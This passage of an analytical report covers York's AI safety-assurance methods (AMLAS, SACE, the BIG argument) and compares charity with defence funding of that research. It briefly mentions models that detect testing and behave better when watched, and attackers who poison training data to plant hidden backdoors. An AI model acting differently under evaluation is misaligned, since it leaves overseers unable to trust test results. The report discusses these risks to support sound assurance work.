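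At the factory bench, AMLAS would show that the camera model detects workers reliably, and SACE would show that the arm slows down in time. Neither deals much with a manager who uses the same camera to time the workers' breaks. The factory could also speed up the line because the arm is now safer, so the owner would gain while the workers faced the same risk as before. PRAISE brings these issues into the case. It partly fills a gap in SACE, which takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. The people who write the case now have to explain why the remaining risk is fair to those who bear it, although they still have no formula for deciding whether it is.

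York intends the argument to cover general-purpose models as well as robots. These models break several of AMLAS's assumptions. AMLAS starts from a component with a defined job, but a large language model that a hospital uses to summarise patients' records can also write poems and give legal advice. AMLAS then requires evidence about the training data, which the hospital has never seen and the model's maker may not disclose. Testing is harder too, because the model can receive any text and may answer the same question differently the next day.

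York starts with how the model will be used, rather than with the model itself. When a language model summarises a patient's record, an obvious hazard is that the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy and a doctor prescribes penicillin. The hospital can therefore require every recorded allergy to appear in the summary. An ordinary computer program can compare the summary with the record and block the summary if an allergy is missing. The hospital then needs much less confidence in the language model, because a simpler part of the system catches its most dangerous mistake. An earlier engineer kept the laser scanner running alongside the camera for the same reason.

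The approach works well when people can name the harm and check for it, but less well for subtler errors. For example, no simple program can detect that a summary is accurate in every detail but misleads readers about how ill the patient is.

It also offers less protection against dangers that come from the model itself rather than from a particular use. A model that can help someone make a weapon is dangerous wherever it runs, and the hospital's safety case would not cover that. The model's maker needs its own safety case, based on what the model can do and how well its safeguards resist attempts to get round them. Test results are also less reliable if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. Pedestrian detectors never do this, so York's older methods did not have to allow for it. The BIG argument includes such concerns in a wider safety case, but how useful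 that is depends on the evidence available to address them.

The Foundation called the BIG argument a "world-first", which somewhat overstates its novelty, because researchers elsewhere had proposed safety cases for advanced AI a year earlier. York's contribution is to connect that work with methods engineers already use for cars and medical devices. McDermid has also been a senior adviser on the international scientific report on advanced AI that governments commissioned for their safety summits.

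### Foundation models and clinicians in 2026

York has since hired people for this newer work. Jing Xu studies the security of foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many purposes, and of systems in which several AI agents work together. Xu is a "proleptic lecturer", which normally means that the university has promised a lectureship when the research fellowship ends, a longer commitment than the usual two- or three-year contract. Yash Deo works on how to evaluate AI models for healthcare.

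Ernest Lim, a doctoral researcher at the Centre, studies the safety of medical consultations that an AI system conducts alone. He is also a practising eye surgeon and heads the science team at Ufonia, whose conversational AI the NHS uses. York gets access to a system already in use with patients, and Ufonia gets safety research on its kind of product. This makes independent checks of the results especially important.

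In November 2025 the Centre also returned to web publishing when it announced the Safe Clinical AI Lab, a website for clinicians and other healthcare workers. According to Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *New healthcare platform launched* (2025), the idea came from a conference on AI safety in the NHS, where clinicians and academics complained of a gap between what developers promise and what their tools do in a hospital. The Body of Knowledge was meant for eleven kinds of user, and many of its pages stayed blank. A site for one profession is easier to complete, and its editors know that their readers work with patients rather than robots. But the site will need continued funding to stay up to date, and the Body of Knowledge was archived because it lacked that.

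### After 2028

The Foundation's grant period ends in 2028, and neither partner seems to have published a plan for what follows. Some of the Centre's commitments will last longer. The DNV project should run until 2029, and a SAINTS student who started a four-year course in autumn 2025 would finish the same year, so York will still have people working on the subject whatever the Foundation decides.

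The Foundation's current strategy, for 2024 to 2029, has three priorities: safer maritime systems, safer and more sustainable infrastructure, and skilled people for safer engineering. The previous strategy had a separate heading for the safety of digital systems, which covered York's work. The Foundation now places the Centre under infrastructure. In the year to June 2025 it awarded about £2.0 million under that heading and £6.4 million under maritime systems. Even under infrastructure, more than half of the money went to a hub for cutting shipping's carbon emissions, which the Foundation runs jointly with its company.

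York's growing interest in ships looks sensible because an application about autonomous vessels would fit the Foundation's main priority. One about hospital robots would have to compete for a smaller share of the funding. If York chooses projects to match the Foundation's priorities, the Centre could become less cross-industry, although its work on cars and healthcare has other funders.

A third grant would probably face more competition than the first. The Foundation has launched a £15 million open call for international programmes and says it wants to strengthen its review of applications. It has also hired Technopolis, a research firm, to evaluate its major programmes. Technopolis judged one of them, a project with the Health and Safety Executive on accident data, very successful as an exploration but found its effect on society less clear. York will probably face similar questions about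 its own effect on society, and it won't be able to answer them with download counts.

The Foundation's past decisions do not clearly indicate whether it will continue its support. It has largely withdrawn from food safety, saying that other organisations are now better placed to continue the work, but it and its predecessor have supported a transport risk centre at Imperial College London for almost 20 years. Money should not be the main obstacle. The company donated less in the year to June 2025, but its operating profit before exceptional costs rose from £5 million to £66 million, so it could afford to give more again.

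If the Foundation leaves, the free guidance is most at risk. UK Research and Innovation pays for students, DNV for work on ships and Keysight for methods it can build into a product. None of them has an obvious reason to pay someone to revise SACE for every industry, answer questions from a small company with no York contract, or correct a page that a hospital relies on.

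## Charity funding compared with defence funding

Armed forces also pay for research on the safety of autonomous machines, and they usually have far more to spend than a charity. They want robots that clear mines, carry supplies and fly where a pilot would be in danger, and commanders need good grounds for relying on them. York could have sought its £12 million from a defence funder. The argument for charity money is that a defence funder would have kept more of the results secret, chosen military problems, excluded foreign partners and civil regulators, and stopped funding the work sooner. Three defence programmes from the same period allow a rough test of that claim.

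| | York's Programme | DARPA's Assured Autonomy | Australia's defence research centre | Dstl and the UK Ministry of Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | £12 million | Total unclear | A$50 million, roughly £30 million | Total for assurance unclear |
| Term | Six years | From 2017 to at least 2022 | Seven years | No end date |
| Who chose the problems | The Foundation chose the field, York the projects | DARPA | The centre, within defence priorities | The ministry |
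| Who took part | Universities, companies and public services in several countries | Research teams, including one at Vanderbilt University | Arms companies, universities and the defence department | Government scientists, suppliers and universities |
| What the public can see | Guidance, papers and project pages | Papers and software tools | Grant outputs officially "not confidential" | The main rules and an introductory guide |
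| After the first funding | The Centre, with less from the Foundation | New programmes with new goals | Unclear | Funding continues |

### DARPA and machines that keep learning

DARPA, the American military's agency for risky research, announced Assured Autonomy in August 2017, three months before York and the Foundation announced their grant (DARPA, 2017). It gave driverless vehicles and uncrewed aircraft as examples. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, existing methods assume that a system does not learn or evolve after deployment. The programme addressed this problem, which Lane's team had described a year earlier.

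DARPA's answer was "continual assurance", in which engineers establish safety at the design stage and then keep checking it while the machine runs. At the factory bench, the engineer might prove that the arm cannot hit anyone as long as the camera locates each person to within ten centimetres. To detect when that assumption fails, a monitor would compare the camera's readings with a second sensor's and slow the arm if they differed by more than ten centimetres.

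DARPA used car brakes to explain the difficulty in a briefing for bidders. Engineers can assure an electronic brake that a driver works with a pedal, but not yet one controlled by a camera, a trained neural network and a controller that learns how the car responds. York later built much of AMLAS around a very similar example, a car that has to notice a pedestrian in time.

The Vanderbilt team worked on test systems for air, land and sea. Vardhan, who was part of the team in 2019 and 2020, studied how to detect inputs unlike the training data and how to find rare failures in learned controllers. If a controller fails in one situation out of 100,000, a tester who picks situations at random will need about 100,000 runs on average to see one failure. Searching for the situations most likely to cause a failure takes less testing. Under AMLAS, the verification team is meant to look for such situations,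 whereas DARPA paid researchers to develop methods that find them.

It is unclear how much DARPA spent. *Assured Autonomy*, a May 2022 entry from DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, still described the programme in the present tense.

### An Australian centre for defence industry

Australia's centre, Trusted Autonomous Systems, is separate from Britain's similarly named Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. Australian Defence Magazine's *First Defence CRC for Trusted Autonomous Systems formed* reports that the government put in A$50 million over seven years, which is about twice as much per year as York's Programme cost. The founding members were BAE Systems Australia, the arms maker DefendTex, RMIT University and the Department of Defence.

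According to OpenGov Asia, Christopher Pyne, then the minister for defence industry, argued against relying on civil work. He said robots used in mines and factories do well in controlled environments but do not suit the uncertain situations in which armed forces operate. McDermid made a similar distinction between closed and open worlds. Pyne would presumably have found York's projects on factories and quarrying of limited use, although public roads and ambulance control rooms are not controlled environments.

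Trusted Autonomous Systems' stated aims also included making Australian industry more competitive. Its chief executive, Glen Schafer, told Defence Connect that it combined university research with industry-led commercialisation. Companies that hope to sell what they develop have a reason to keep the details confidential. The official GrantConnect record marks the grant's outputs as not confidential, but that may not cover everything the individual projects produced.

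The same record describes the award as closed and non-competitive, whereas the Foundation at least began with an open call.

### Dstl's guide and the ministry's rules

In Britain, the Ministry of Defence relies on Dstl for much of its research. Stockel (2023), in *Progress and challenges in Defence R&D for operational Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, gives Dstl's turnover as about £875 million and its spending with industry as about £450 million. Stockel adds that Dstl does only the work that must be done inside government for reasons of security and international collaboration. A general method for checking training data can be developed outside a secret laboratory, so Dstl had good reason to get one from a university.

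Dstl's spending on assurance is hard to separate from its other spending. A personal blog, amahmud, puts Dstl's AI programme at about £80 million over four years and its autonomy programme at £30 million to £40 million a year. Even if those figures are right, most of the money probably goes on developing systems rather than assuring them.

In 2021 Dstl published a free introduction to the subject, *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, which it calls a "biscuit book" because people can dip into it over tea. The book cites Ashmore's survey with York and divides a model's possible inputs in much the same way. A Dstl scientist has said that AMLAS also influenced the book, but AMLAS is not among the references, so its influence was probably on the general approach.

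Dstl's guide also recommends doing as many of the tests as possible on the hardware that will go into the finished system. Developers often train a model on large machines and then run it on a small one that stores numbers less precisely, which may change the model's answers.

The UK Ministry of Defence's rules on AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, cover software that recognises objects in surveillance pictures, systems that help to plan missions, and language models that handle personnel matters, but not low-risk office tools. Staff rate each use of AI by the likelihood and impact of the ethical risks that remain after precautions. The rating determines who must approve that use, and the most serious cases go to one of the ministry's top two officials or, exceptionally, to ministers. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds,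 staff must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

The ministry says training data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and credits the survey by Ashmore and colleagues in a footnote. Criteria that a Dstl scientist and two York researchers wrote down in a charity's programme therefore now apply to military AI, though only as recommended practice, because the ministry uses "must" for requirements. It does require separate data for training, testing and independent verification, as AMLAS does.

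### Openness

Some of this defence-funded research is public. The DARPA teams published papers, and the *Assured Autonomy Tools Portal* gives the public access to the programme's software. DARPA asked for open-source software for a later programme, CLARA, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US Department of Defense, is also public.

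Some of this material may be easier to reuse than York's. People can normally change open-source software and pass it on, but York's licence for the 2021 edition of AMLAS does not let them distribute an altered version. The British government usually publishes material on its website under a licence that allows adaptation, so a hospital could probably rewrite Dstl's guide more freely than York's.

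Secrecy increases as the work gets closer to real military use. The ministry published the first part of JSP 936 but replaced references to its internal policies with a placeholder. *Supporting Resources*, a page on a military ethics site developed with Dstl, says that the second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public. Under the rules, any model trained on classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data. If the air force trained a vehicle detector on secret drone footage, outsiders could read how to build a safety case for it but could not see the test results, so they could not tell whether the method had revealed the detector's mistakes.

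York had a milder version of this problem, because companies such as Bosch also keep their test results private. A company can choose to release an embarrassing result, but a researcher who publishes classified data may be committing a crime.

In *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities*, Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues (2022) criticised the secrecy of defence research on campus. They examined 13 British institutions with significant Ministry of Defence funding and found 65 research programmes that they thought might contribute to autonomous weapons. They put projects with too little public information to judge, such as one described in a single sentence, in a separate category. The campaign behind the report wants a treaty restricting such weapons, so it may have seen risks where others would not, but anyone can check whether a project has a proper public description. York, which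 was not among the 13, published a page for each of its 26 demonstrator projects.

### Choice of use cases

Defence researchers often use civil examples. Dstl's guide discusses loans, medical diagnosis and animals on country roads, and DARPA's briefing used car brakes. But these examples do not show which systems the funder wants to put into service. DARPA (2020) said it was funding the work because a lack of assurance was holding back the use of learning systems in critical defence situations.

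Research in a real workplace needs a funder who wants the results. Eleven of York's 26 projects were in health and social care. A defence ministry might pay to study how medics use AI in a field hospital, but it would have little reason to send researchers to the Welsh Ambulance Service or a strawberry farm.

This matters more for some questions than for others. A method for finding gaps in a set of training pictures should work for both a delivery van and an army truck, so DARPA or Dstl could have produced something like the middle stages of AMLAS. But the ASSIST team learned about the AI by observing and interviewing ambulance staff, and work on drones would not have given it that knowledge. NHS Digital's companion to AMLAS also drew on problems particular to medicine, such as how a hospital and a manufacturer divide responsibility for monitoring.

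Because York's programme was broad, its projects were small and many pages in the Body of Knowledge were blank. DARPA concentrated on learning systems and expected its teams to build tools. An engineer who needs software to search for rare failures may get more from DARPA's programme.

### Foreign partners and civil regulators

York invited applications from anywhere in the world, and its first projects involved organisations in Sweden, Italy and Japan. Defence programmes can also include foreign participants. DARPA usually lets foreigners bid if they comply with American security and export rules. The Australian centre's founders included the local arm of a British company, and a Dstl expert helped plan the centre.

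However, these were close allies, and defence rules slow wider cooperation. The Ministry of Defence tells staff to check whether foreign export controls cover a system's data as well as its algorithms and models, because a restriction could stop Britain from modifying the system later. Such checks would burden a small project.

Some partners might also have refused defence funding. In March 2017 the Science Council of Japan reaffirmed its long-standing opposition to military research at universities. Nagoya and Kanagawa universities, which joined the TIGARS project on driverless vehicles the following year, might have hesitated to do the same work with money from a foreign defence ministry.

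The difference is smaller for regulators. York required project teams to involve them and later trained some of their staff, which a military programme would have had less reason to do. But military and civil regulators already read each other's guidance. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) took account of advice from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority and from foreign aviation regulators. A health regulator might feel less comfortable at a workshop run by a weapons programme than at one run by York, though nobody seems to have asked health regulators about this.

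### Continuity

Charity funding has not clearly been more continuous than defence funding. The Foundation has supported York since 2018 and should do so until 2028, though probably at less than half the earlier annual rate. Australia's DST Group planned defence research centres for five to seven years, with one possible extension of up to three years, for a maximum of ten years. That is about as long as York's two grants together.

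DARPA, by contrast, ends a programme and starts another with a new goal, so researchers have to compete again. Vanderbilt did so successfully, and Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ANSR program* lists it with SRI International, the University of California, Berkeley, and Rockwell Collins in a team developing an assurance framework for AI that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The people and skills carried over, but a new programme does not necessarily pay anyone to maintain the old one's tools.

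Defence bodies also let guidance age. The online version of Dstl's guide dates from December 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. York revised AMLAS in 2025, but its Body of Knowledge is archived.

Rules that people have to follow tend to last longer. The Ministry of Defence undertakes to review JSP 936 at least every two years, and has a strong reason to, because its own staff and suppliers will complain if the rules no longer fit the technology. York's guidance has no permanent owner like the Ministry, with a budget and a need for it.

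### Machines, data and the power to insist

Defence funding could have given York access to machines and performance records that the Foundation did not have. York depended on partners for machines, and some of its projects ended up with none to test. Armed forces own aircraft, ships and vehicles, and they record how these perform in heat, dust and bad weather. With access to a fleet, York could have followed a safety case for years and compared the case's predictions with what went wrong, which a £130,000 project could not do.

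A ministry can also require its suppliers to follow a method, whereas York can only recommend AMLAS to a carmaker. Under JSP 936, staff who buy AI must require suppliers to demonstrate their competence, so a firm that wants the contract has to provide evidence. The staff should also consider writing access to data and algorithms into the contract.

So far the armed forces have not used this power on behalf of AMLAS. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates the safety of British military aircraft, lists AMLAS as guidance "available for consideration", along with a European civil aviation roadmap, a standard still in preparation and objectives from the Safety Critical Systems Club. This is a useful endorsement from a regulator independent of York, but applicants remain free to choose whether to use AMLAS.

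The ministry's practice also lags behind its general rules. In a cover note to JSP 936, officials called the rules an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. The rules require staff to monitor a system's performance in service, but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* found that contracts did not yet include concrete terms for this. In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying the rules, including the handling of evidence and how people work with AI, according to a machine-written summary in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*.

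Defence projects are not always larger than charity-funded ones, even when the defence funder has a bigger budget. According to amahmud, one recent British defence competition for continuous assurance tools offered awards of about £250,000. That is close to the average for York's demonstrators.

A researcher whose funder urgently wants a machine in service may find it harder to report that the evidence is too weak. The American framework of 2025 starts from the view that the Department of Defense must field AI faster than before to remain competitive. JSP 936 accepts that ethical risks may sometimes require trade-offs with operational effectiveness, and asks a senior officer to ensure that staff identify and manage them. The Foundation also wanted safe machines to come into use, but it was not waiting for any particular one.

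### York's own defence links

The contrast between charity and defence funding is also less clear because York's safety group had worked with the defence sector for decades. In the 2000s the Ministry of Defence, the trade department and a public research council jointly funded a Defence and Aerospace Research Partnership on high-integrity real-time systems. Its members included York, BAE Systems, Rolls-Royce and QinetiQ, according to papers from the time. BAE Systems also sponsored a centre for dependable computing in York's computer science department. McDermid advised the ministry and was lead author of a defence standard on safety.

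The Foundation therefore funded expertise that defence money had helped to build. Some of the earlier research was as open as anything the Programme produced. For example, anyone can use the Goal Structuring Notation, and York's engineers taught it to people from many industries long before 2018.

The links continued during the Programme. Two of the 19 fellows came from Dstl, and Ashmore's visit led to the survey that the Ministry of Defence now cites. Dstl presumably kept paying Ashmore's salary while he worked on it, in which case the ministry had already helped pay for the passage that it later copied into its rules. Adelard also had links to both York and Dstl, and describes its York-funded work on TIGARS alongside a project for Dstl on templates for assurance cases.

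The published terms of the Foundation's grant do not seem to forbid defence work. A ban would have been odd, since the Foundation's company had a naval business and the 2016 review suggested testing inspection robots on naval ships. The Foundation also gave £10 million to the Alan Turing Institute, one of the 13 institutions that Griffiths and colleagues examined because of their defence funding. Other contracts at York may contain unpublished restrictions.

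The main partnerships and awards the Centre has announced since 2024, with DNV, Keysight and ARIA, all concern civil ships or cars. It does not appear to have announced a defence contract. This is weak evidence that it has none, because defence customers do not always want publicity, but the subjects of its larger awards do not suggest a move into weapons.

### Other civil money

Besides defence funders, York could have asked Britain's research councils to pay for much of the research behind AMLAS. The councils were already funding university work on AI, and one of them later launched the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. But they mainly fund research at British institutions, so York would probably have found it harder to get money for a Japanese company's share of a project, or for several years of courses and website upkeep.

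The Safety Critical Systems Club's working group on autonomous systems (SASWG), made up of professional volunteers, published *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) for developers, safety engineers and regulators in every industry. Volunteers can therefore write cross-industry guidance without a £10 million grant. The group sets objectives and leaves readers to justify what counts as "appropriate" or "suitable" in their own setting. It deliberately says little about regulation.

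AMLAS gives more practical help because a team can follow it stage by stage. The two are compatible enough that an earlier edition of the Safety Critical Systems Club's document included a table matching its objectives to those of AMLAS. People with other jobs, including in defence, volunteered their time to both. The Foundation's money mattered most for work that volunteers seldom do, such as running 26 projects and training over 1,000 people.

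### Carrying civil guidance into military use

Much military equipment raises ordinary safety questions. A self-driving army truck must not hit people working on its base, and York's guidance should apply to it almost unchanged. The ministry tells programmes to use civil standards where possible and then address the "military delta", meaning the differences between civil and military use.

An army might buy a driverless truck with a good record on marked roads, then want to drive it across a field at night, without headlights, while an enemy jams its satellite navigation. Staff would have to identify these differences and test how far performance drops. SACE helps because it requires the developer to describe the conditions in which the truck is safe, which the army can compare with its own.

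The Military Aviation Authority also uses AMLAS for safety, to protect the crew and the people below. Its notice concerns AI that affects an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety features. For early applications, it recommends freezing the model after training and adding a monitor built with traditional techniques, much as the factory kept its laser scanner.

Some engineers doubt that AMLAS is ready for the most dangerous civil or military systems. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) argue in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* that its methods are still developing and are not yet tailored to the highest levels of assurance. Under the general standard for electronic safety systems, engineers assign each function a level based on risk, and higher levels require more evidence. AMLAS includes more independent checking as the danger rises but has no such scale. This gap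 is real, although Barker and colleagues had an interest in finding one because they were proposing their own approach.

#### When harm is intended

A pedestrian detector can err on the side of caution because a false alarm usually causes only a needless stop. A model that selects a missile's target has no similarly safe error. It may kill patients if it mistakes an ambulance for an armoured truck, and soldiers may die if it misses the truck. Engineers can measure both error rates, but those rates don't determine how many mistaken strikes on ambulances are acceptable. SACE doesn't settle that question either, and the answer depends on the laws of war and political judgement.

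The Ministry of Defence handles this by separating harmful effects from intended military effects. The death of an enemy soldier in a lawful attack does not count as a safety failure. Staff must still identify everyone the system affects, including the targets, and assess the effects on each group. They should also show that the benefits of using AI outweigh its wider negative effects.

A safety case can still help with part of the problem. An engineer could use one to argue that the missile will not explode while soldiers load it, that it will not leave a defined area, and that its detector recognises ambulances in the expected conditions. None of these claims establishes that an attack is justified, so a commander who treated the safety case as permission to fire would be misusing it.

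Even comparing AI with human performance is harder in defence. Paterson and colleagues could base a requirement for a stop-sign detector on how many signs careful drivers miss per 1,000 miles. The ministry allows a similar argument, that AI carries no more risk than the people or equipment it replaces. But there are probably few reliable figures for how often soldiers misidentify vehicles under fire, because nobody can repeat a battle to count the mistakes.

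#### When an enemy adapts

The other difference is that an enemy looks for and exploits a model's weaknesses. Suppose a detector misses 100 of the 10,000 vehicles in its test pictures, and nearly all of those are under one kind of camouflage netting. The netting stays rare on civil roads, so about 1% might be a fair prediction of the miss rate there. In a war, the enemy may discover this weakness and put the netting on every vehicle. The detector then misses almost all of them, although neither the model nor the tests have changed.

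This undermines the four properties of good data. A dataset can be relevant, complete and balanced for the conditions its makers expected, but an enemy will try to create other conditions. AMLAS helps a team find the netting problem if someone thinks to test for it, but it helps less against an opponent who keeps inventing new problems.

Dstl recommends "red teaming", in which people deliberately try to defeat the system. It also warns that an attacker who alters a small amount of training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that shows up only in particular circumstances. Ordinary tests may never produce those circumstances. Monitoring the system in service helps, but an enemy may wait to use the backdoor until it matters most.

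Safe behaviour can become a weakness in military use. If a delivery robot stops whenever someone stands in front of it, the delay is annoying but unlikely to hurt anyone. An army supply truck with the same rule would let one person halt a convoy in an ambush. The ministry therefore asks designers to consider carefully whether a failing system should stop or keep operating. In civil guidance, stopping is often a sensible last resort, except in places such as a level crossing, where it would be dangerous.

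Civil systems also have adversaries, such as criminals who may attack a hospital's software or teenagers who may put stickers on road signs to confuse cars. York included cybersecurity's effect on safety in the Body of Knowledge, and TIGARS produced a note on the subject. The military problem is more severe because the opponent may be a state with its own laboratory, captured equipment and years to prepare.

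York cannot control whether arms makers use its guidance, because AMLAS is free to everyone and its licence does not exclude weapons. Under the campaign's scheme, Griffiths and colleagues would place a project on regulating autonomous technology in the lowest risk category, and dual-use research that might help to legitimise autonomous weapons one category higher. York's guidance could fall into either category. It may save lives if it leads a manufacturer to discover that a detector confuses ambulances with trucks, but it may also lead to deaths if a safety case that looks thorough leads a government to field a weapon it would otherwise have rejected.
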